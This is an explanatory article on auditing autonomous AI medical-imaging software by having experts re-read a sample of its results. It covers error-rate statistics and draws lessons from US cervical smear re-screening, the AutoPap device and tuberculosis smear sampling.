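# Expert Re-reading of a Sample of AI Results in Medical Imaging

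## How re-reading a sample can monitor a whole system

Sampled re-reading is a quality-control method in which software first reads every medical image, such as a retinal photograph or a chest X-ray, and experts later re-read a selected portion to find out how well the whole system works. The method matters most in autonomous reporting, where software issues a result without any clinician looking at the image. The idea is older than today's software. American laboratories were already re-screening a share of their negative cervical smears in the 1990s.

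Health services have good reason to leave clinicians out of some readings. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the United Kingdom's shortfall of radiologists at 30%, and most images in a screening programme show nothing wrong. But mistakes are harder to detect among the results that software reports as normal. A false alarm is discovered when somebody examines the patient, whereas a patient whose disease the software misses is sent home, and the error may stay hidden until symptoms appear.

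### From the camera to the score

Aravind Eye Hospitals in southern India use Google software to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Staff at a diabetes clinic take up to three photographs of each eye, and widen the pupil with drops only if every photograph is too poor to grade. The software grades the eye on a five-step scale from no retinopathy to the proliferative stage, and separately checks for signs of swelling near the centre of the retina. A patient is referred to an ophthalmologist if either eye is graded moderate or worse, shows signs of swelling, or cannot be graded. The other patients are not referred, and nobody at these clinics does a full eye examination that might show the software was wrong.

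About once a quarter, the programme draws roughly 400 images at random from all uses of the software. Three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 grade each image and settle any disagreements. Their agreed grade is the reference reading, the standard for judging whether the software's result was right or wrong. The programme then counts the software's agreements and errors.

The expert who re-reads an image should not know the software's result. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that when reviewers see a program's output and change little, the output may be accurate or the reviewers may be relying on it, and the record doesn't show which. Hiding the result removes that problem, but only partly if the sample contains only images that the software passed, because the expert can then guess the result. Including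 some flagged images helps. Disagreements also need a further opinion before they are counted as software errors. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of programs that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies. The proportion may well differ for images, which that study didn't cover, but disagreements over images need a further opinion for the same reason.

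### Why this is a check on the system

Poursoltan and colleagues distinguish a human "in the loop", who reviews each output and decides whether to use it, from a human "on the loop", who reviews selected cases after the software has acted. Sampled re-reading leaves most patients without a check of their own results. It protects them only indirectly, by showing whether the process that produced those results still works.

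Besides the software, that process includes the camera, the staff who operate it, the cut-off between normal and abnormal, and the rule for referral. If the software grades a severe case as moderate, it has made an error, but Aravind's referral rule still sends the patient to an ophthalmologist. Accurate software does little for a clinic whose camera has drifted out of adjustment. Drift, in the wider sense, is any change over time in patients, equipment or practice that can alter the software's accuracy. It is the reason to draw a fresh sample every few months instead of relying on the trial done before launch.

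Cheaper sources of warning may not replace expert re-reading. Radiology departments have long run discrepancy audits, which compare a radiologist's report with a second opinion. Nash and colleagues point out that these audits are impossible when no radiologist writes the first report. They doubt that incident reports can replace the audits, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that software has classified as normal. Another option is to monitor the software's outputs without any expert reading. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes methods that compare the current distribution of a model's predictions with an earlier one. These methods are cheap and can cover every image, but a sudden rise in the share of normal results might come from healthier patients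 or from failing software, and it takes a reference reading to tell which.

### Catching errors and estimating their rate

Re-reading a sample of AI results catches some individual errors, but it is far better for estimating how common errors are among all the results.

Let N be the number of normal results and r the false omission rate, which is the share of results called normal that are in fact abnormal. Let f be the sampling fraction, the share of results that go for re-reading. The normal results then contain r × N errors. A random sample picks up a fraction f of them on average, so a perfect reviewer catches about

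f × r × N errors and leaves (1 − f) × r × N.

Suppose that software passes 90,000 images as normal in a year, that 0.5% of those results are wrong, and that experts re-read 10% of the images. Of the 450 errors, the experts would find about 45, leaving about 405 patients with a wrong result. Even 45 assumes that the experts miss no errors in their sample, and the cervical laboratories discovered that real reviewers do miss some. Re-reading a small sample does little by itself to reduce the residual risk, which is the harm that programme staff must still expect from uncaught errors. To catch half the errors this way, the experts would have to re-read half the images.

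The same 45 errors in 9,000 re-read results also give an estimated error rate of 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35% to 0.65%. This estimate applies to all 90,000 results, including the 81,000 that nobody re-read.

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of images re-read, n, and very little on the sampling fraction. The standard error of an observed rate r is about √(r(1 − r)/n), which does not include the total number of images, N. If the true rate is 1% and experts re-read 1,000 images from a million, the margin is about ±0.62 percentage points. If the 1,000 images come from 10,000, the margin is still about ±0.59 points, although the sampling fraction is a hundred times larger. Under a flat 10% rule, a clinic with 2,000 normal results would therefore re-read only 200, too few to learn much, while a programme with two million would re-read 200,000,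 probably more than it needs.

Rarer errors require a larger sample. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a proposal for auditing the errors that clinicians and language models share, uses the principle that if a serious outcome occurs in about 1% of cases, an auditor needs about 1,000 adjudicated cases to expect 10 such outcomes. The paper treats this as a minimum for detecting them, well below what a precise estimate would require.

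All of this holds for a random sample, in which chance alone decides, with known probabilities, which results are re-read. A targeted sample consists of images that look more likely to contain errors, such as blurred ones. Suppose half of the 450 errors were among the blurriest 9,000 images. Re-reading those images would catch 225 errors, compared with about 45 in a random sample of the same size. But the error rate in the targeted sample would be 2.5%, five times the true rate for all the images, and no one could tell this from the sample alone.

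### The accuracy measures

The following counts are invented. They extend the same example to every image the software read, with a perfect reference reading for each.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the image | 4,050 | 5,950 | 10,000 |
| Software reports normal | 450 | 89,550 | 90,000 |
| Total | 4,500 | 95,500 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease, here 4.5%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, here 4,050 of 4,500, or 90%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it passes as normal, here 89,550 of 95,500, or about 93.8%. The false omission rate, calculated across the second row, is the share of cases passed as normal that are diseased, here 450 of 90,000, or 0.5%.

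The same 450 errors can therefore sound alarming or trivial. The software misses one in ten patients with the disease, but only one in 200 of its normal results is wrong, because most people in the programme never had the disease.

The false omission rate can also change when the software's performance stays the same. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that statisticians generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, while predictive values shift with prevalence. The false omission rate is one minus the negative predictive value, so it shifts too. If prevalence in the example doubled to 9% and the software performed as before, the false omission rate would rise to about 1.04%. A reviewer who saw only the re-read normal results might conclude that the software had got worse, when the actual change was that a larger share of patients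 had the disease. More people with the disease would still be going home with a normal result.

### From re-read normals to sensitivity

Re-reading normal results gives the false omission rate directly, but not sensitivity, which also depends on how many diseased patients the software flagged. To calculate sensitivity, the programme must also confirm which flagged patients have the disease, usually through the examinations that follow a referral.

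Even then there is a trap. In the example, follow-up confirms 4,050 diseased patients among the flagged, and re-reading turns up 45 among the normals. Dividing 4,050 by 4,095 gives a sensitivity of 98.9%, which is badly wrong. The 45 came from a tenth of the normal results and stand for about 450. The correct sum is

sensitivity = confirmed flagged cases ÷ (confirmed flagged cases + misses found ÷ f),

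or 4,050 ÷ (4,050 + 45 ÷ 0.1), which is 90%.

Statisticians call the error verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people are screened for cancer. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the people who had biopsies gives a sensitivity of 50 out of 55, or 91%. Applying each group's biopsy results to the whole group gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, which lowers the sensitivity to 57%.

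Their main worry is that the corrected figure is unstable when there are few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. A single patient can therefore shift the result by ten points or more. They found the same problem in published research. One study of self-collected swabs for cervical disease reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have cut to 70%. The estimate was more stable in a heart-imaging study with 32 misses, where changing that number to 25 or 40 moved it only from 65% to 68% or 62%. With 45 errors found, the invented programme could place its sensitivity between roughly 87% and 93%, assuming follow-up had settled every flagged case.

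The standard correction also assumes that only the test result influences who gets checked. Random selection guarantees this, but the assumption fails when doctors order biopsies for the patients they are worried about.

### When the sample finds no errors

A clean sample is welcome, and it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose experts re-read n normal results and find every one correct. If the true error rate is p, and the images are independent, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

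(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this exact form for trials in which no adverse event occurs. Taking logarithms gives the shortcut p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the rule to Hanley and recommend it for n above 30. They were addressing surgeons who had begun to report complication rates of zero during the boom in keyhole surgery.

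For n = 300, the rule gives 3/300, or 1%; the exact value is 0.99%. Three hundred re-reads without an error are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 1%, which would mean as many as 900 missed patients among 90,000 normal results. If the true rate were 0.5%, as in the example, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 22% of the time, even though 450 people had a wrong result. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 3,000 re-reads without an error. Tuberculosis programmes use related reasoning to set pass-or-fail sample sizes.

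### What a bad sample can set off

A programme should decide what counts as bad performance before the experts start reading. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a formal test of whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful margin fixed in advance. Few products seem to come with such a test. The same paper cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. A sample can also be too small to show whether performance is acceptable. If the confidence interval straddles the limit, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends adjudicating more cases or restricting the software's use. This seems right, because an inconclusive sample does not justify carrying on as before.

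Recalling patients comes first, but the sample identifies only the affected patients it included. In the example, the clinic can telephone 45 patients. It knows that about 405 others exist, but not who they are. To find them, it would have to re-read the remaining 81,000 images, or a smaller group if the 45 errors share a camera or a clinic.

Changing the threshold is quicker. Many AI tools give each image a score, and the service using the tool chooses the score above which an image counts as abnormal. A lower threshold misses fewer cases but flags more images, which means more false alarms and more work for the clinicians who follow them up. Poursoltan and colleagues also list more frequent audits, a narrower range of tasks for the software, temporary suspension and permanent withdrawal. Suspension sends every image back to human readers, which is hard for a service that no longer has enough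 of them.

Retraining the software is slower, and it requires knowing why performance declined. Guan and colleagues recommend looking for the cause after detecting a decline and before correcting it. If a new camera produces darker pictures, adjusting the camera may be better than retraining. Guan and colleagues also warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model updated on new data loses some of what it had learned before, perhaps how to recognize a rare form of the disease. Experts therefore need to re-read a new sample of results from the retrained program.

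*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) examines European Union rules for prostate software that issues its most confident negative results without a radiologist. Under these rules, the manufacturer must run a monitoring plan, report serious incidents, take corrective action and send safety notices to users. The hospital must assign competent people to oversee the system.

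### Whether safety guidance describes such a monitor

Engineers in other safety-critical industries write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe to operate in a particular setting. The University of York's method for machine learning, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), builds one in six stages, the last of which covers deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring at that stage into two kinds. Online monitoring continuously compares the running software's performance with its safety requirements and triggers a fallback if the software doesn't meet them. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that might make those requirements out of date. In one application, to software for diagnosing prostate cancer, staff encountered a hazard the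 designers had not foreseen when the program classified a cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue.

Sampled expert re-reading does not appear under either heading and fits neither very well. Like online monitoring, it measures performance against a requirement, but it cannot do so when a normal result goes out, because the correct reading becomes available only weeks later, and only for a fraction of the images. A series of re-read samples could still serve as evidence in an AMLAS safety case that the software continues to meet its requirements.

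NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* comes closer to hospital practice. It treats safety as a property of the whole clinical pathway. It calls for the manufacturer and the hospital to agree on how they will share routine monitoring, and for fail-safes that are ready to deploy, since degradation can be hard to spot. It gives no sampling method, sample size or schedule. Paterson and colleagues themselves list how to design monitoring that keeps the evidence valid through a system's life as an open question, so a hospital that follows AMLAS fully must still work out how many images to re-read.

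## Re-screening negative cervical smears in the United States

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a glass slide of cells from the neck of the womb. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker who specializes in such slides, searches it under a microscope for cells that could lead to cancer and passes anything abnormal to a pathologist. The work is slow and tiring. *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection* (Koss, 1989) reports that each slide holds 50,000 to 300,000 cells and takes five minutes or more to read carefully. If the cytotechnologist sees nothing wrong, usually nobody else looks at the slide.

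In 1987 The Wall Street Journal ran articles on cancers that laboratories had missed. According to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the articles blamed excessive workloads, poor staff education and a lack of quality control. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the next year. Press coverage helped bring the law about, according to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Between 1992 and 1994, regulators closed ten laboratories as threats to public health.

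Koss reports that even before the law, laboratories had to re-screen 10% of their negative smears to get a federal licence for interstate business, and that they could choose the slides however they liked. Koss saw little value in this because at most one smear in ten is abnormal, so the re-screened slides could all be correctly read as negative without providing any information about the quality of the laboratory's work.

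### What the rule requires today

The current rule appears in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations. A laboratory must review slides from at least 10% of the gynecological cases that its cytotechnologists have interpreted as negative. It must choose these cases at random from its whole caseload and include some from women with a higher than average probability of cervical cancer. A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist does the second reading. The laboratory cannot report the results until this is complete, so it can correct any error it finds in the sample before the woman hears her result.

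Under the same regulation, a supervisor sets each cytotechnologist's workload based partly on a review of 10% of that person's negative cases, and reassesses it at least every six months. Nobody may read more than 100 slides in 24 hours. When a woman has a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must also re-read all her negative smears that it still has from the previous five years.

Laboratories decide for themselves which women count as higher-risk. In a survey reported in *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (Goyal, 2025), 78.5% of 492 laboratories included women with an untreated abnormal smear in the previous year, and 67.3% included women with a recent abnormal biopsy. The terminology also varies. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2021) uses the heading "Targeted Re-examination" for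 a 10% sample that laboratories must select at random.

Re-screening 10% of negatives gives only a small sample for judging one cytotechnologist. Koss considered 12,000 cases a year a reasonable limit for one person, so roughly 1,200 of that person's slides would be re-screened. If 0.5% of the negatives were wrong, the sample would contain about six errors on average, but in most years the number could fall anywhere between two and 11 by chance alone, and a supervisor could easily mistake that variation for a difference in skill.

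Laboratories summarize their errors as a false-negative rate, which is one minus sensitivity. In the CDC's example, a laboratory detects 20 abnormal slides among 1,000 and finds five more on re-reading the other 980, so its false-negative rate is 5 ÷ 25, or 20%. The CDC put the lowest rate that manual screening could achieve at 5%, and thought that a rate above 20% might call for an investigation. A laboratory that re-reads only a tenth of its negatives has to multiply the misses it finds by ten before calculating the rate. The calculation also assumes that the second reader finds every miss, which a trial of an automated screening machine showed can be far from true.

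### AutoPap

AutoPap scanned slides with a high-speed video microscope, and its software ranked them by the probability that they contained abnormal cells. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved it in September 1995 as a quality-control system for slides that people had already read, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1995). NeoPath, its manufacturer, also wanted it to do the first reading. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* records that an FDA advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and called for more prospective studies. NeoPath then submitted data from about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*, and the FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998.

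According to the FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), AutoPap could identify up to 25% of the slides it processed as needing no further review, and it had to identify at least 15% for a second manual review. Out of 10,000 slides, a laboratory could file up to 2,500 as normal without any human reading. Cytotechnologists would read the rest, and at least 1,500 slides would go to a second reader. Laboratories were not to use the machine on slides they had designated high-risk. Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* put the extra cost at $8 to $12 a smear.

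*The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) analysed 25,124 slides from AutoPap's clinical trial. Wilbur had also been the lead author of a 1998 report on AutoPap as a primary screener, so this was not an outsider's assessment. In one arm, cytotechnologists read the slides and the laboratory then re-screened its routine sample, as in ordinary practice. Under the federal rule, that sample is a random tenth of the negatives, including some from higher-risk women. In the other arm, AutoPap's ranking determined which slides people read a second time.

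| | Routine manual re-screening | AutoPap-selected re-screening |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of slides | Random 10% of negatives, including some from higher-risk women | Slides the software ranked as most suspicious, at least 15% of those processed |
| Errors found | 11 | 80 |
| Share of errors missed by the re-screen | 73% | 34% |
| Errors implied in the re-read slides | About 41 | About 121 |
| Fall in the laboratory's false-negative rate | Less than 1 point | 5.7 points |

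These figures count a slide as abnormal if it shows at least atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance, the mildest category of abnormality. When only low-grade lesions or worse are counted, routine re-screening missed every error in its sample and AutoPap-selected re-screening missed 58.8%, though few slides were involved.

The fourth row of the table is calculated from the two above it. If readers missed 73% of the errors, the 11 they found were 27% of the total, which was therefore about 41 (11 ÷ 0.27). For AutoPap, the total was about 121 (80 ÷ 0.66). AutoPap's sevenfold advantage seems to have two causes. Its selection contained about three times as many errors, partly because it was larger, and the readers caught about 2.4 times as large a share of them. They may have looked harder at slides that a machine had singled out, or the machine may have tended to select slides whose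 abnormal cells were easier to see.

Renshaw and colleagues give AutoPap's reduction of the laboratory's false-negative rate as both 5.7% and more than 25%. These figures are compatible if the first is in percentage points and the second is relative. For 80 extra detections to lower the rate by 5.7 points, there must have been about 1,400 abnormal slides in all (80 ÷ 0.057). The 11 detections from routine re-screening would then lower it by 0.8 points, which matches the reported "less than 1%". A fall of 5.7 points is more than a quarter of the starting rate if that rate was below about 23%, which is consistent with their statement that the 73% miss rate was more than three times the rate in primary screening. If the first reading missed about 22% of the abnormal slides, it missed roughly 300, and routine re-screening recovered 11 of them.

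### Correcting for an imperfect reviewer

Second readers probably do so badly because the first reader has already removed the easy cases. The CDC's list of common reasons for laboratory misses includes slides with only a few abnormal cells and slides where blood or inflammation hides them, and these problems remain on the second reading. The second reader also knows that more than 99% of re-screened slides are normal, which is unlikely to improve their attention.

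The remedy is to divide the number of errors found by the reviewer's own sensitivity. If s is that sensitivity and f is the sampling fraction, then

errors among all negative results = errors found ÷ (s × f).

In the invented programme of the previous section, a random tenth of the normal results contained 45 errors. A reviewer with 27% sensitivity would find about 12 of them. Someone who assumed these were the only errors would estimate the false omission rate at 0.13% instead of 0.5%, and the programme's sensitivity at 97% instead of 90%. American laboratories seem to have made this mistake for years. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009) note in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* that most laboratories report sensitivities well above 95% from re-screening, while large blinded studies have found a sensitivity of around 80% for routine screening.

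The effect is worse for a single cytotechnologist. Of the six errors expected in a year's sample, the reviewer would find fewer than two on average, and in about one year in five would find none. Someone reading a record with no errors could not tell whether the cytotechnologist had made few errors or the reviewer had missed them.

The corrected figure is only as reliable as its inputs. The count of eleven is so small that random variation alone would allow anything from about 20 to 73 errors in the sample. The 27% came from particular laboratories in one trial, so another laboratory would have to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors. It cannot do this through ordinary re-screening, because nobody knows in advance which of the negative slides are abnormal.

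### Rapid prescreening

One solution is rapid prescreening, in which one cytotechnologist looks briefly at every slide before another reads it in full. The full reading identifies the abnormal slides that ordinary re-screening lacks, so the laboratory can count how many of them the brief look caught.

Renshaw, Brimo and Auger used this method on 51,792 routine smears at the McGill University Health Center in Montreal between November 2006 and February 2008. Prescreeners spent 45 to 90 seconds on each slide and recorded it as negative or as needing review, without marking the slide. A different cytotechnologist then read the slide in full without knowing the prescreener's result. If both judged it negative, that result was final. If either thought it abnormal, a pathologist made the final diagnosis, which served as the reference reading. The study excluded smears from high-risk clinics because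 a pathologist reviewed all of them anyway.

The laboratory corrects for the abnormal slides that prescreeners miss by dividing the apparent false-negative rate of full screening by the prescreeners' sensitivity. If prescreeners flag half of the abnormal slides, an apparent false-negative rate of 7% becomes 14%, and the sensitivity of full screening is 86%. At McGill, the sensitivity of full screening was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the second. Individual cytotechnologists ranged from 64% to 100%, but some of that spread must be chance. One person read only 281 slides, of which about nine would have been abnormal at the laboratory's average rate.

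Even the corrected figures may be too high. The method assumes that a prescreener is as likely to spot an abnormal slide that the full reader misses as one that the full reader catches. Both readers will probably miss a smear with a handful of abnormal cells, and comparing their results will not reveal the error.

At 45 to 90 seconds a slide, prescreening all 51,792 smears would take roughly 650 to 1,300 hours. Re-reading a tenth of the negatives at Koss's five minutes each would take about 420 hours. McGill therefore used perhaps one and a half to three times as much staff time as the American rule would require. The extra time seems worthwhile, because it gave McGill a second look at every slide and a measure of its checkers' performance. Laboratories in Canada and the United Kingdom use prescreening, but it is not routine in the United States.

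Renshaw and colleagues also tested a simpler indicator, the share of slides that each cytotechnologist calls abnormal. This share may help identify a bad laboratory, but it can't distinguish between good readers. Its correlation with individual sensitivity was 0.83 when the laboratory's sensitivity was 85%, but only 0.28 when the laboratory's sensitivity was 88%. There was no correlation in a subgroup of cytotechnologists with a combined sensitivity of 95%.

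### Seeding known positives

A laboratory can also test its reviewers by adding slides known to be abnormal to those they review. Castanon (2020), in *Technological advances*, describes this practice in Wales. When the national screening programme began there in 1999, every laboratory rapidly reviewed all slides that the first reader had called normal or inadequate. At least two laboratories added known positives to test the rapid review. British guidance had preferred rapid review of every slide to full re-screening of 10%, because the two methods seemed equally sensitive in preventing false negatives.

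If reviewers catch 15 of 20 seeded slides, their sensitivity is 75% and the laboratory should multiply the number of errors they find by 1.33. But with only 20 slides, the true sensitivity could be from about 51% to 91%, so the multiplier could be from 1.1 to 2. Seeding with textbook examples of cancer would greatly overstate the reviewers' ability to find the faint abnormalities that a first reader overlooks. Slides that an earlier reader had missed would make a fairer test.

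Koss had objected to seeding in routine screening a decade earlier because it takes time, disrupts the numbering of slides and creates false records, and because experienced cytotechnologists learn to recognize the planted slides and read them with special care. Koss thought the method might weed out totally incompetent screeners but would not uncover subtler weaknesses. Digital images should reduce some of these problems, since a copied image need not carry old ink marks or an odd label.

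### Random samples against targeted ones

AutoPap used software to find suspicious slides, but a laboratory can also target its re-screening using only its own records. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) describes a trial of this approach with smears from 11 clinical sources. The share of smears showing definite lesions or cancer ranged from 0% to 43% across the sources. The laboratory re-screened every negative smear from sources where more than 20% of results were abnormal, and only 5% of the negatives from the rest. This yielded a false-negative fraction of 5.9%, compared with 3% when it re-screened a random 10% of all negatives.

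The CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* reviews re-screening studies and includes results from a state laboratory, where the yield depended strongly on the choice of slides. Reviewers reclassified 0.7% of the negatives in a random sample, 1.5% of those from a high-risk population, and 13.6% of earlier negative smears from women later diagnosed with a high-grade lesion or cancer. Koss considered this last kind of review, of a patient's old slides, the best method of quality control. But it starts with women whose disease has already been found, and a reviewer who knows the outcome may see abnormalities that a colleague could reasonably have passed.

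Only the yield from the random sample reflects the laboratory as a whole. The CDC accepts focused review for identifying problem areas, such as a particular member of staff, but not for calculating a false-negative rate or comparing laboratories.

The AutoPap trial is the best evidence here for targeted re-screening, though its two samples differed in size. Increasing routine re-screening from 10% to 15% of slides would raise its detections from 11 to about 17, still far fewer than the 80 found by targeting. Random re-screening is a poor use of cytotechnologists' time if the aim is to find individual women with a missed abnormality, and re-reading every slide is hardly better. After inspectors found serious deficiencies at a Rhode Island hospital laboratory in 1993, the hospital had almost 30,000 smears re-read, and the original result was correct in 99.4% of cases. At five minutes a slide,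 that is about 14 hours of reading for each error found.

Only random samples measure errors on slides that nobody suspects. AutoPap sent the slides it ranked as most suspicious for a second review. If the software failed to recognize some kind of lesion, slides with that lesion would tend to rank low, and some would fall in the quarter that no person read. More second readings at the top of the ranking would never expose the problem. A random sample of the archived slides could expose it, provided that the laboratory knew how sensitive its reviewers were. If reviewers miss 73% of errors, even a random sample gives a badly wrong error rate.

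The American rule uses one sample both to measure the error rate and to find missed errors, which makes it less effective at each. Including higher-risk women helps reviewers find slightly more errors, but it also raises the apparent error rate unless the laboratory records why it chose each slide and weights the results accordingly. Two samples would work better. A modest random sample with seeded slides could measure the error rate, and reviewers could spend the rest of their time on the slides most likely to have been misread.

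Cervical screening can tolerate a weak check better than many programmes because women are screened repeatedly. The CDC calculates that if each smear has a 25% chance of missing a lesion, three annual smears would all miss it only 1.6% of the time. This assumes the misses are independent, but Koss points out that some lesions are hard to sample or shed few abnormal cells, so a woman's smears may miss the same lesion every time.

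### Where AI devices stand

Newer software has mostly kept a person in the first reading. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a Hologic system that scans the slide and uses a neural network to pick out the cells and clusters that look most relevant. The system displays them in a gallery beside the image of the whole sample. A cytotechnologist or pathologist must look through the entire gallery and remains responsible for the diagnosis. Hologic has locked the algorithm, so it does not change as it processes cases.

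A qualified person still interprets each Genius case, so the 10% rule still applies to the negatives. It now checks the combined work of the reader and the software. If the network leaves an abnormal cell out of the gallery, the first reader may miss it, and so may a second reader who relies on the same gallery. The regulation requires a review of the slides and does not mention galleries. A laboratory that wants an independent check should have its second readers search the whole image.

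AccessGUDID's *DEVICE* entry for the BD FocalPoint, AutoPap's successor, lists it as in commercial distribution, and it still sorts some slides into a group that gets no further review. The American 10% requirement applies to cases that qualified individuals have interpreted as negative, which leaves out slides that the machine archived by itself. The regulation requires laboratories with automated devices to follow the manufacturer's instructions and the other applicable requirements, but it sets no separate sampling fraction for results that only a machine has read. Wales, which began using FocalPoint in this way in October 2012, required a manual check of about 20% of the samples that the machine had classified as negative before the laboratory could report them.

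## Tuberculosis programmes: sample sizes set by a pass-or-fail rule

Tuberculosis programmes also used to re-read a flat 10% of their negative sputum smears, which suited neither large nor small laboratories. In 2002, international guidelines gave them another method, in which a programme decides what level of performance it will not accept, then works out how many slides it must re-read to detect performance that poor.

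A sputum smear is a slide of mucus that a patient has coughed up. A technician stains it so that tuberculosis bacteria appear red against blue, and searches about 100 microscope fields for them. In many poor countries this has been the main test for the disease, and often the only one. People read the slides, but monitoring their work poses a similar problem to monitoring autonomous software, because nobody routinely looks again at a slide reported as negative.

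CDC and the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL) in the United States coordinated the guidelines, which recommended that programmes stop re-reading every positive slide and 10% of the negatives and use lot quality assurance sampling instead. The method comes from factories, where an inspector tests a few items from a batch, or lot, and accepts or rejects the whole batch on the result. In a smear laboratory, the lot is a year's negative slides.

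### From a standard to a number of slides

The programme sets the worst performance it will accept, the number of errors it will allow in the sample (the acceptance number), and the chance it will tolerate of a wrong verdict, here a 5% chance of passing a laboratory that is exactly at the limit. These three choices determine the sample size.

With an acceptance number of zero, the calculation is the one behind the rule of three, worked in reverse. The programme chooses p, the share of wrong negative results that it will not accept, and solves for n, the number of negatives to re-read:

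n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

Selvakumar, Murthy and colleagues (2005), in *Lot Quality Assurance Sampling of Sputum Acid-Fast Bacillus Smears*, applied the method in India. They assumed 80% sensitivity, 100% specificity and 10% of slides positive, and allowed no errors. Under these assumptions, a technician who reads 1,000 slides reports 100 as positive, all correctly. Those 100 are 80% of the true positives, so there are 125 true positives, and the other 25 are among the 900 slides reported as negative. This makes p 25 ÷ 900, or 2.78%, and n 2.996 ÷ 0.0282, which rounds up to 107 negatives. Since a tenth of the slides are positive, the whole sample would be about 119.

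The guidelines' table gives 96, the number used in India, for a laboratory with 1,000 negatives a year. Part of the gap arises because 1,000 is a small lot, and each slide re-read leaves fewer in which errors could hide. An exact calculation for a lot of that size needs about 101 negatives, or 112 slides. The rest seems to come from a bell-curve approximation, which requires the expected number of errors to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

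n ≈ 1.645² × (1 − p) ÷ p.

With p rounded to 2.8%, this gives 94 negatives. Correcting for the size of the lot lowers that to 86, or 96 slides including positives, and the same steps reproduce the table's figures for laboratories of other sizes with 10% positive slides. But a bell curve is a poor approximation when only two or three errors are expected. With 86 negatives, a laboratory at the limit has an 8% or 9% chance of passing, not 5%. This is a small loss of assurance, and the sample is a seventh smaller than a 5% chance would require.

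As the yearly number of negatives rises from 200 to 50,000, the sample grows only from 72 slides to 104. The share of positive slides matters much more. A laboratory with 1,000 negatives needs 180 slides if 5% of its slides are positive, but only 33 if 30% are, because at a given sensitivity, a laboratory with more positive slides also has more missed positives among its negatives. Requiring 90% sensitivity instead of 80% raises the Indian sample from 96 slides to 203.

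Some programmes use the same sample size for every laboratory. *Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program* describes a Ugandan network that re-reads 40 slides a year from each one. That number suits a laboratory where about a quarter of the slides are positive. If only 10% are positive, a laboratory with 80% sensitivity would pass with no errors found about 36% of the time.

### Twelve centres in Tamil Nadu

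Selvakumar and colleagues tested the method on 12 microscopy centres in one subdistrict. The national reference laboratory in Chennai re-read eight slides from each centre every month without knowing the first result, and an umpire settled disagreements. The 96 slides re-read from each centre were about 1% of the busiest centre's 8,715 slides and 29% of the smallest centre's 332. Re-reading 10% of negative slides would have meant 781 from the busiest centre and 29 from the smallest.

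CDC and APHL suggest a technician can examine about 20 slides a day without losing quality. At that pace, one centre's sample takes roughly five working days a year, and the samples from all 12 centres take about 58 days.

Under the older check, a low overall error rate could hide a high error rate among negative slides. Every month a supervisor who knew the original results had re-read all the positive slides and five negatives from each centre, and passed the centre if its overall error rate was no more than 5%. At the busiest centre the supervisor disagreed with nine of 60 negatives, or 15%. The centre still passed, because the calculation also included 901 positives, nearly all of them correct, which brought the overall rate down to 1.3%. The blinded sample found only minor errors there, although a 15% error rate should have produced about 13 misses. The supervisor may have picked out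 doubtful negatives to re-read.

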